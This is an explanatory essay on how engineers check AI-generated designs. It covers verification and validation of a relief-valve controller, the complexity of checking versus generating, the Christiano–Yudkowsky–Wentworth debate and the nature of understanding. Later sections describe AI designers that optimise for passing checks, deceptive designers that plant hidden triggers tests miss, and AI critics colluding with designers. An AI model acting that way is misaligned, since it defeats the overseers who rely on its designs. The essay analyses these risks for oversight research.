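# Checking AI-generated engineering designs: human understanding, the cost of verification, and machine-checked proof

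## How engineers decide that a design is safe to build

Before anyone builds a bridge, a computer chip or a chemical plant, engineers check the design. A design is a description complete enough to build from, such as source code, a circuit description, a drawing or a plant layout. Engineers check whether the finished thing will do its job and whether it could hurt somebody, while changes are still cheap. Until recently, people did nearly all of the designing and checking. Some engineers produced the design, and others read it, did calculations, built prototypes and tried to break them.

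AI systems now do a growing share of engineering design, much of it as agents that plan a task and call software tools to carry it out. Schweidtmann and Demeyer write in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) that agents can already propose designs faster than anyone can check them. They also point out that mistakes have worse consequences in some fields than in others. A software company can often withdraw a faulty release within minutes, but a workshop may already have fabricated a wrongly specified vessel by the time someone notices. Whether checking can keep up, and who or what should do it, depends on what each kind of check can establish, which is easiest to see in a small case.

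### A relief valve and its specification

For example, a steel vessel in a chemical plant might be rated for 12 bar, about twelve times atmospheric pressure. Above that pressure no one guarantees that the vessel is safe, and far enough above it the steel fails. A small computer, the controller, reads a pressure sensor and commands a relief valve to open, which lets gas out, or to shut. The software's one safety requirement is to command the valve open within 100 milliseconds whenever the pressure reading is 9 bar or more. Real vessels normally also have a spring-loaded valve that opens without software, but the vessel in this example does not. The program runs in a loop, each time taking a reading, comparing it with the 9 bar limit and setting the valve command.

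The safety duty is a specification, an explicit statement of what a design must do and must never do. Mathematically, it requires that for every time t at which the reading is at least 9 bar, there is a time between t and t + 100 ms at which the command is "open". This covers only the reading and the command, so the requirement can be met even when the sensor is wrong or the valve sticks. It also includes nothing the controller must never do, so a program that always holds the valve open satisfies it, even though the plant could then never produce anything. A usable specification would also require the controller to keep the valve shut at ordinary working pressure.

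Verification means establishing that a design meets its specification. For the controller, this means establishing that the program issues the command in time whenever the reading reaches 9 bar. Validation means establishing that the specification, if met, gives people what they need in the real world. Here they need a vessel that stays intact, and the figures of 9 bar and 100 ms are somebody's judgement about how to achieve that.

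That judgement can be wrong. Suppose that in the worst foreseeable accident the pressure climbs by 5 bar per second, and that the valve takes 300 ms to open after the command. The pressure rises by 0.5 bar during the software's 100 ms and by another 1.5 bar while the valve opens, so it peaks at about 11 bar, inside the rating. Now suppose that a runaway reaction can push the pressure up at 10 bar per second. The same calculation gives a peak of 13 bar, which exceeds the vessel's rating even though the software did everything the specification required. Verifying the program would not have revealed the problem.

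In practice people use the two words loosely. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on AI in software and chip design, discusses simulators and proof tools under the heading "trust and validation", though much of what those tools do is strictly verification.

### Reading, testing, simulating, proving

Engineers can check the controller in several ways, and a typing error shows how these differ. Suppose the specification requires the valve to open at a reading of 9 bar or more, but the programmer wrote "greater than 9". The valve then stays shut when the reading is exactly 9.0 bar.

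In human review, a person examines a design to judge whether it is acceptable. A reviewer reading the code may notice the wrong comparison sign. She would also check the units, since the sensor might report kilopascals, look for anything that could delay the loop, such as writing to a log file, and work out what the program does when a wire breaks and the reading drops to zero. She can also ask why the limit is 9 bar, so review can serve validation as well as verification. The result is a judgement, and its quality depends on her skill and on the time and attention she had. If she overlooks the comparison sign, the review record won't show that she missed it.

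To test a design, an engineer runs it, or a physical copy of it, on chosen inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. The tester might feed in 8.5 bar and expect the valve to stay shut, then feed in 9.5 bar and time the command to open. The faulty program passes both tests but fails a third at exactly 9.0 bar, and experienced testers check boundary values to catch faults like this. Tests on real equipment can also catch faults that aren't in the code, such as a loose connector. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, an intermediate approach, the engineer wires the real controller to a computer that imitates the vessel in real time. In *The Intelligent Workflow*, an essay based on a year of interviews with engineers, researchers and executives, Grosser (2025) expects this kind of testing to run continuously through a project instead of serving as a final check.

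A passed test shows that the design behaved properly on that occasion with that input. That may be nearly enough for the simplest controller. If its sensor can report 4,096 different values, a tester can try them all in an afternoon. But many controllers average recent readings to suppress noise, so their response depends on the sequence of readings. A sequence of ten readings has 4,096^10, or about 10^36, possibilities, which is too many to test.

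In a simulation, a computer uses a mathematical model of a design and its surroundings to calculate how the design would behave. The engineer models the gas, the heat of the reaction and the flow through the open valve, and then simulates the accident. This would reveal the difference between 5 and 10 bar per second, which makes simulation valuable for validation. The typing error would probably go unnoticed, because its effect is so small. If the loop takes 20 ms and the simulated pressure rises by 5 bar per second, a reading of exactly 9.0 is followed by 9.1 on the next pass, so the valve opens only 20 ms late and the curve on the screen looks normal.

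Simulation results are reliable only to the extent that the model resembles the world, and more realistic models take longer to run. Grosser rates conventional solvers as slow, very accurate and best for final validation. He rates AI surrogates, which are models trained to predict a solver's output, as very fast but variable in accuracy, and would use them for early screening.

A formal proof shows that a design meets a formal specification, in steps that a machine can check. It requires a mathematical description of both the program and the requirement. For the controller, the proof has two main steps. The first shows that in every pass through the loop, whatever happened earlier, a reading of 9 bar or more leads to the instruction that commands the valve to open. The second shows that every pass finishes within 20 ms on this processor. The command therefore comes within 20 ms of the reading,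 well inside the limit. With the typing error in place, the first step fails at exactly 9.0 bar, so the proof cannot be completed.

When the proof succeeds, it covers all 10^36 sequences of ten readings and every longer sequence, but only for the program as the engineer described it and the requirement as the engineer wrote it. It does not cover a sticking valve or the reaction that adds 10 bar per second. The 20 ms figure is a claim about hardware, so someone has to establish it separately.

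Each method misses some problems that another can catch, so engineers combine them. A named person then has to take responsibility for deciding that the evidence, though incomplete, is good enough to call the design safe to build. In the workflow that Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose for process plants, automated tools run layers of checks, up to and including relief cases like this one, and an accountable engineer reviews the results and authorizes the change before anyone acts on it.

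### What AI systems can now design

AI agents have written a working C compiler, which turns source code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on a processor called Frostbite, which delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple type of processor that executes instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the advantage fell to 3.83 times. These figures come from tests on a stand-in for the chip before manufacture, so the physical chip may perform better or worse.

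Frostbite is also a single success that its makers chose to announce. On a benchmark covered in The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, the best AI agent scored only 16.6%. The big suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, offer agents too, but Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that these "all answer to older tools".

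Schweidtmann and Demeyer cite early studies in which AI turned written descriptions of process plants into flowsheets (diagrams of the equipment and the flows between it) and then into simulations, about as well as expert engineers. They add that such a demonstration is still a long way from a design ready for construction. Demeyer founded a company that develops software for this work, so he has no commercial reason to understate what such software can do.

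The most widely used measure of how much an AI system can do unaided is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In March 2025, the best horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

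The trend is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Fithian, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

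For anyone who has to approve a design, the 50% success rate matters more than the 27-hour time horizon, because a relief-valve controller that works half the time is useless. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

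The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside two AI companies, at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam disputes the extrapolation, not METR's own measurements, but gaps that wide suggest that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to horizons on ordinary engineering work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is itself a checking task, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*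 (2026).

### Three positions

People who accept that AI systems will produce more and more designs still disagree about what should happen before anyone builds them. One view is that humans must understand a design, not just approve it, before it goes into use. They must know how its parts produce its behaviour well enough to predict what it does under changed conditions and where it fails. An engineer who understood the valve controller could say, without running it, what happens when the sensor wire breaks. Grosser comes close to this view when he says the main risk is that an organization loses the ability to explain why a design is safe. AI-designed radio chips are the obvious hard case for this view, because they can work even though engineers struggle to explain their layouts.

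A second view is economic. Checking takes time and money, so a check is worth doing only if the faults it prevents would cost more. If the system that wrote the controller makes mistakes rarely enough, further checks will eventually cost more than they save, and on this view engineers should build without them.

According to the third view, proof and automated checks can replace human review, so no person has to read the code. Tschand and colleagues report that in the most reliable chip verification workflows, formal verification engines, simulators or proof tools already check what the AI model produces. Schweidtmann and Demeyer want such tools in plant engineering too, but they call human review indispensable there because experienced engineers bring judgement and accountability that automated checks cannot provide.

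The three views lead to different decisions about some designs. A valve controller that no human has read but that has a complete machine-checked proof would satisfy the third view but not the first. Someone who holds the second view might build a controller that nobody had read or proved, if its designer had a long enough clean record.

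## Whether checking a design is easier than making one

All three views rest on assumptions about how hard checking is. If a design takes far less effort to check than to make, a few engineers can keep up with many AI designers. If checking takes as much work as designing, the queue of unchecked designs grows each time the AI designers get faster. People who expect checking to be easier often appeal to the theory of computation, where the question has an exact form.

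### Problems with quick checks

A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. Cook gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes the product, a computer can confirm the right pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on factors being so much harder to find than to check.

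Computer scientists put problems like these in a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, where n is the length of the problem. A method that needs 2^n steps doesn't qualify, because each extra symbol doubles the number of steps. When n is 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

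The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem can ignore the certificate. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly.

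Bill Gasarch lists his reasons for believing this in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Many people have looked for a quick way to solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They have all failed, though Gasarch adds that this is not mathematical evidence. He finds it more persuasive that a quick method for SAT would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

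This helps the engineer with the relief valve only if a claim like "this design is safe" has a short certificate.

### A short proof that nothing cheaper exists

Some claims do have one even though they cover infinitely many cases. Suppose a plant needs relief valves that can release at least 4 kg of gas per second, with at least 1 kg/s going through fast valves. Fast valves cost €3,000 per kg/s of capacity, and standard valves cost €2,000. If the plant can buy any amount of fast capacity x and standard capacity y, the task is to minimise the cost in thousands of euros, 3x + 2y, while keeping x + y ≥ 4, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

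A designer proposes x = 1 and y = 3. It takes a few seconds to confirm that this satisfies the three conditions and costs 9. Confirming that nothing cheaper would do looks much harder, because there are infinitely many other combinations. But the designer can also hand over two multipliers, 2 for the first condition and 1 for the second. The checker multiplies and adds:

2(x + y) + x ≥ 2 × 4 + 1, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≥ 9.

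The left side is exactly the cost, so every combination that meets the conditions costs at least 9.

The checker doesn't need to know how the designer found the multipliers, or whether the designer is any good. As long as the multipliers aren't negative, a bad choice can't make a false claim look true. With multipliers of 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the sum is 3x + y ≥ 6. Since y is at least 0, that shows only that the cost is at least 6, which is true but too weak to prove the claim.

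Problems of this type, whose costs and conditions are weighted sums, are called linear programs. Whenever a linear program has a best answer, multipliers exist that prove it is the best. Cook notes that a phone may be able to verify an answer that took a powerful computer to find. He also points out that it is usually harder to show that a problem has no solution than to show that it has one, because it's hard to know when you have looked long enough. Here, though, the same two multipliers that prove the answer is the best also prove that no combination fits a budget of 8.

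### Claims about every input

A safety claim also covers every case, but it rarely has such a convenient structure. The valve controller is safe only if no sequence of readings ever makes it miss its deadline. A single failing input is an ideal certificate for the opposite claim, that the controller is faulty. Anyone who doubts that the typing error matters can feed in 9.0 bar and see that the valve stays shut.

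Deciding whether a circuit without memory breaks its specification on some input is in NP and is as hard as SAT. The circuit is correct if no such input exists, but nobody knows a type of certificate that is short for every correct circuit, and most experts doubt that there is one. Checking programs in general is even harder, because no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

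So the belief that P and NP differ is an odd reason for optimism about checking. If they differ, no method can quickly establish, for every circuit of this kind, whether it has a failing input. A computer could do this if P and NP were the same.

A 64-bit adder, a circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers, has 128 input bits and therefore 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Random sampling doesn't help much if the fault is rare. If the adder fails on exactly one input, a billion random tests have about 3 chances in 10^30 of finding it.

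Yet an engineer can prove the simplest adder correct with pencil and paper. The adder works one column at a time, as children do at school. Each column receives two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1, so the engineer has only eight cases to check. The engineer then confirms that the circuit consists of 64 copies of this column, each passing its carry to the next. The first column correctly starts with a carry of 0, and any column that receives the right carry passes the right carry on, so all 64 columns are right. Engineers can also prove faster adders correct, but these work out many carries at once and need a longer argument.

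The general results rule out only a quick method that works for every design someone might submit, so a particular design may still be easy to check. A designer who wants people to be able to check the work can choose a structure that has a short proof and hand over the proof with the design.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard these problems are that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

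OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound for every c once n is large enough, along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a separate refutation, found by a Claude model, that also has a Lean proof. The website hosting the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n) instead of cn. It shrinks relative to n, but too slowly for any computer to ever benefit. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the algorithm's two versions just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Chip designers who use SAT solvers to find failing inputs will keep the solvers they have. Fortnow predicts in Computational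 Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new approach will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that practical solvers use.

P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm is very far from quick in the technical sense, and Fortnow notes that it does not help with other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The closest recent advance came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had treated the algebraic question as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

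Almost nothing has changed for an engineer approving a design. Confirming that an input makes the design fail is as quick as it was before October, and proving that no such input exists is still slow in practice. The refutation does weaken one argument for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which people also believed partly because decades of human attempts to disprove it had failed. Similar failures turned out to be a poor guide to whether the refuted hypothesis was true.

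A larger practical change is that AI systems now find many solutions that people used to consider out of reach, even though no one has settled P versus NP. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI that could fill in and verify the details of one of his papers was a long way off. In under five years, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. Proofs are a favourable case because a machine can check them. The dispute among AI safety researchers is mostly about work that machines cannot check as neatly.

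### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people can't check the work of a much more capable designer. The essay appears on the website of MIRI, the AI research institute he co-founded. His main concern is an AI system far more intelligent than any person, and plans large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, rather than a design as small as a relief valve. But his reasoning doesn't depend on the scale of the plan.

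Yudkowsky argues that a more capable designer searches through options that people never consider, so they can't go through the alternatives in their heads. The design's consequences also depend on a world that people only partly understand. A plan that people could not have devised works because of something they didn't know, so they lack the knowledge to predict its results. He concludes that no output of such a system is both powerful enough for his purpose and safe to use based on a human check.

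His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could see its complete, correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then.

The example supports part of his conclusion. A medieval craftsman with a working air conditioner could check that it cools the air by putting his hand in front of it. He couldn't tell what else it might do, and neither could its inventors. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, but chemists didn't show until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try, and that with unlimited retries people would eventually learn which ideas work. His argument is therefore strongest for designs that nobody can try out safely, or that do their harm late.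 Engineers can test a relief valve on a rig, for example, but they can't rehearse every accident that a whole plant might have over thirty years.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that practical experience shows verification is much easier than generation in nearly every field of research and development. One of his examples is the GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. A large organisation needs years to develop a good one, but a customer can check one by running programs on it, comparing the answers with those from an older chip, and measuring the speed.

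Christiano considers it completely clear that checking a chip design is easier than making one when the checker can experiment on the finished chip. He thinks this is almost certainly also true when the checker has only the design and the manufacturing process to go on, as an engineer does when approving a design before construction, but he says he has less first-hand experience of that case.

His other examples also have conditions. He says software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it, ask for clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. In theoretical computer science, he says, even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea. Recognising an important idea is less demanding than confirming that it contains no mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several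 landmark proofs in his own field and had to trust the authors and other readers.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, objected that people get the intuition that checking is easier than solving from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check by definition. He argued that NP therefore supports the intuition only for problems that are easy to check. He used Turing's result as a counterexample: writing a program that eventually stops is trivial ("print hello" will do), but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

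Christiano answered that a checker can reject a program that is too hard to check. Suppose the checker asks for a program that stops and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The checker can send it back and ask for one that more obviously stops. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a higher pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

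This is a good answer for much of engineering. The engineer responsible for the valve controller can refuse any program whose timing is hard to work out, and programmers of safety-critical software often follow rules that have this effect, such as a fixed upper limit on the number of passes through every loop. However, the engineer may have to turn down a better design because it is harder to follow.

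Wentworth thought the answer failed against someone trying to fool the checker. That person would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't, rather than submit one that looks doubtful. Wentworth added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, he argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if including an error carried the same penalty.

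He also argued that a checker can get help. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but it's usually easy to confirm one once someone points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had explained it. If they still disagreed, the person claiming a hole could settle it by breaking into the system. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on the same principle in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, which describes one AI model pointing out possible bugs for a person to evaluate.

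This makes it much easier to confirm faults. It helps less in showing that a design has none, because a critic who reports nothing may have missed something. Wentworth made a related point about Christiano's evidence. If there were security holes that people couldn't recognise even with help, they wouldn't appear on anyone's list of examples. Christiano responded that researchers could still look for intermediate cases, such as a flaw that takes ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that he hadn't seen any.

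Wentworth's other objection is that in most fields the hard part is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, and a checker who lacks that expertise can't make up for it with effort. Someone who isn't a programmer can see whether a program works but won't think to ask whether another programmer could safely modify it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Instagram as an example of easy checking, since any layperson can quickly see whether the website works. But a layperson who sees photographs loading doesn't see whether the company stores her password safely, and may never think to ask.

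OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example from mathematics. A computer had checked the proof, but the paper didn't give the input size below which the algorithm just tries every possibility. Szeider thought to ask for that size, which matters more to a practising engineer than the theorem does.

Wentworth believes that most goods in his own house have flaws he would pay to remove if he knew about them, such as a desk and screen whose position gradually gives him a sore neck. One reply is that this doesn't make checking harder than making, since someone who can't spot what is wrong with a desk is unlikely to build a better one. That is correct, but checking can be a hundred times easier than designing and still be too hard for the people who have to do it. Wentworth says that for his purposes, one property that people can't check is enough to block delegation if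 their survival depends on it. An engineer approving a pressure vessel has the same problem on a smaller scale. If she never asks about the reaction that adds 10 bar per second, she may approve an unsafe vessel even though checking it was easier than designing it.

Neither side has measured any of this across a range of fields. Wentworth considers his view testable but says the tests would be expensive, because someone would have to investigate many products in depth. For now, both sides argue from examples involving very different designers. Christiano draws mostly on people who want their work to succeed, Wentworth on companies that sell what customers notice, and Yudkowsky on an AI system that may want to kill everyone.

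### When the designer makes honest mistakes

Christiano's position is strongest when the designer is trying to produce a good design and will say truthfully how it works. The checker can then send back anything unclear, ask where the weak points are and believe the answer. Any faults are accidental, and ordinary tests catch them reasonably well because nobody has put them where the tests would miss them.

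The air-conditioner argument is also weaker if the designer is honest. The medieval craftsman saw a design without an explanation, but a teacher could have shown him that a gas heats up when a pump compresses it and cools when it expands. Yudkowsky says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. In his account, people lack a source of knowledge they can trust. An honest designer would be one, provided people have time to learn from it.

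An honest designer can't warn the checker about a problem that both have overlooked. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published, in good faith, a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Wentworth's point about knowing what to ask still applies, although the checker can now consult the designer.

### When training rewards a good appearance

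A designer can mislead a checker without intending to, if some process has selected its designs for how well they do on the check. AI training is such a process. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that help:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
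- a computer can check many at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and improves on the best. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, where the score is itself the goal.

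Engineering scores usually measure only part of what people want. The claim that a controller opened the valve on time in all 10,000 simulated accidents meets Wei's conditions well, but the claim that the vessel will survive thirty years of use takes thirty years to check. If the law is right, AI will improve fastest at designing for the first kind of goal. Training can also teach a model to get a high score instead of doing the task.

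Selection has the same effect without any training. Suppose an AI system writes 200 versions of the valve controller and an engineer keeps the one that responds fastest in tests. Each version has an independent 1% chance of leaving out the routine that detects a broken sensor wire, and versions without it are always the fastest because they do less work. The version the engineer keeps therefore lacks the routine with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

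Christiano replies that someone trying as hard as possible to make a chip that people will think is useful will usually make a useful one, because faking it is harder than making it. This seems right for a GPU that customers can run on their own programs, since that test is close to how they will use it. It is much less convincing for the controller, where leaving out a safeguard is easier than including one and improves the speed test score. Sending designs back also becomes riskier. If a check catches 90% of faulty designs each time, a designer that can only produce faulty ones will need ten attempts on average to get one through.

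Wentworth's argument about expertise therefore matters more here than it does with an honest designer. Selection does not protect the things that the checker forgot to ask about.

### When the designer wants to deceive

A deceptive designer knows about the checks and works around them. A dishonest programmer could make the valve stay shut after one particular sequence of ten readings out of the 10^36 possible. Running a billion random tests per second for a year would have less than one chance in 10^19 of hitting that sequence. The programmer would choose one that occurs in a real runaway reaction and in none of the standard tests.

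Explanations lose most of their value when the designer chooses them for their effect on the checker. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can be sure of seeing through even a human opponent of equal intelligence, and that good behaviour proves little when a system knows it is being observed. Christiano's observations about chips and papers are little reassurance here, because they come from fields where most people are not trying to sabotage the product.

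His point about confirming faults holds up better. Once a hidden trigger is found, it is easy to demonstrate, whoever put it there. The checker can still refuse code that is hard to follow, which leaves fewer places to hide a trigger. AI critics can help search for triggers as long as they aren't colluding with the designer. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to strike bargains in which the critic lets the design through in return for a share of the gains.

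A certificate such as the multipliers 2 and 1 proves the same thing whether a careful engineer or a liar supplied it. Likewise, a complete proof that the controller always commands the valve open would rule out the hidden trigger and every accidental fault in that logic. The proof would not help if the designer had specified a seal that it knew would swell and jam the valve after a year of contact with the gas. A checker who doesn't know that chemistry will leave it out of the specification, so Yudkowsky's argument applies in full.

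## What it means to understand a design

A checker can use two multipliers to confirm that a mix of relief valves is the cheapest, without knowing how the designer found the multipliers. People who want humans to understand a design before it goes into use are asking for more than this kind of check. In everyday speech, "understanding" can mean anything from vague familiarity to mastery, so they need a test for whether someone understands a design.

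### What someone who understands a design can do

Someone who understands a design can say which parts produce which behaviour, predict the effect of a change and tell where the design stops working. Suppose a version of the valve controller takes a pressure reading every 20 ms, averages the last eight readings to suppress noise, and opens the valve when the average reaches 9 bar. An engineer who understands it knows that averaging delays its response. When pressure climbs steadily, the average of eight readings equals the pressure 3.5 readings ago, so the controller reacts about 70 ms late, within its limit of 100 ms. If a colleague slows the loop to 40 ms to make room for another task, the delay doubles to 140 ms and exceeds the limit, even though the code that commands the valve hasn't changed.

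She can also find a fault in the original version. If the pressure jumps from 8 bar to 9.2 bar and stays there, the average reaches 9 bar only when seven of the eight readings are high. The seventh high reading comes 120 ms after the first, which is too late. She worked all this out without running the program.

This way of defining understanding comes from the philosophy of science. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and if the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues explain in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Passing this test is sufficient, but there may be other ways to show that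 a theory is intelligible. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the test because it lets an experimenter judge from results alone whether scientists have understood something.

De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, adapt the test to machines. A device is intelligible to someone who can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without having to operate it. A radiologist who knows how different settings will change an MRI image passes, even without having tried every setting. Their looser criterion requires only that someone can achieve an aim by using the device. By that standard, anyone who can drive to work understands a car well enough for that purpose. An engineer approving a design needs a causal explanation of how the structure produces the effect, which is what De Jong and De Haro expect of designers.

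The explanation doesn't have to include fundamental physics. De Regt and colleagues point out that engineers had working explanations of pressure and corrosion in steam boilers long before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. They also say that engineers want explanations of failures to help someone redesign the system so that it doesn't fail again.

Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the people using it, so it can be intelligible to one group and not to another. A review of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the concern that "context" could become a catch-all that explains very little. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, one that supports reasoning and revision. They make the context more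 specific by tying what counts as adequate to the person, the object and the purpose.

In the valve example, the person trying to understand the design might be the engineer who approves the controller or the operator on the night shift. The operator needs to know what the valve will do if the sensor wire breaks, but not how the program averages readings. What they need to understand might be the program or the whole vessel. Programmers can understand a program without reading the compiled machine code. The purpose is usually to find faults or respond to them.

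Zhu and colleagues add that truth does not depend on the person. An operator who believes the valve opens when the wire breaks is wrong if it stays shut, even if that belief has served her well so far.

They would set the task, the permitted tools and the pass criteria before testing anyone, and repeat the test when the system or the person's responsibilities change. People can rehearse correct answers, so the examiner should ask about a change the engineer hasn't seen before. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, want researchers to be able to answer for their work without AI. Zhu and colleagues are more permissive about tools. A sensible rule is to allow engineers whatever tools they would have at hand when they needed the knowledge, which in an emergency may be very few.

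### What people mistake for understanding

An engineer may know that the controller passed all its tests, or that a computer has checked a proof of it, and still not know what would happen if the loop slowed down. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings, which someone has checked by accepted methods, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They note that a mathematician can check a proof line by line and learn that a result is true without learning why.

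An explanation can also be satisfying but wrong. The mathematicians who accepted Kempe's mistaken proof about map colouring presumably felt they understood why the result was true. Other explanations are satisfying because they leave things out. De Regt and colleagues report that accident models that trace a single line of causes are easy to grasp and useful for assigning blame, but models of the whole system do more to improve safety. "The controller averages its readings, so noise can't fool it" is a true and satisfying explanation of the valve program, but someone who knows only this won't foresee the 120 ms delay.

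Understanding a design is different from understanding the AI system that produced it. *Understandability principle*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, states that the more people understand what is going on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it, meaning getting it to pursue the goals they intend. The entry describes the principle as so broad that it is close to a slogan. It also lists a more controversial version, Yudkowsky's "effability principle", which states that people are safer the better they can describe how the smaller pieces of an AI's thinking fit together.

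Knowledge of this kind would help an engineer judge whether the designer might have hidden a trigger in the valve controller. She couldn't use it to find how long the averaging takes, but she can work that out from the program, even if she knows nothing about the AI that wrote it. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar argument about science, that people can use an AI model to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model's computation. They still need evidence that the model's results describe the phenomenon.

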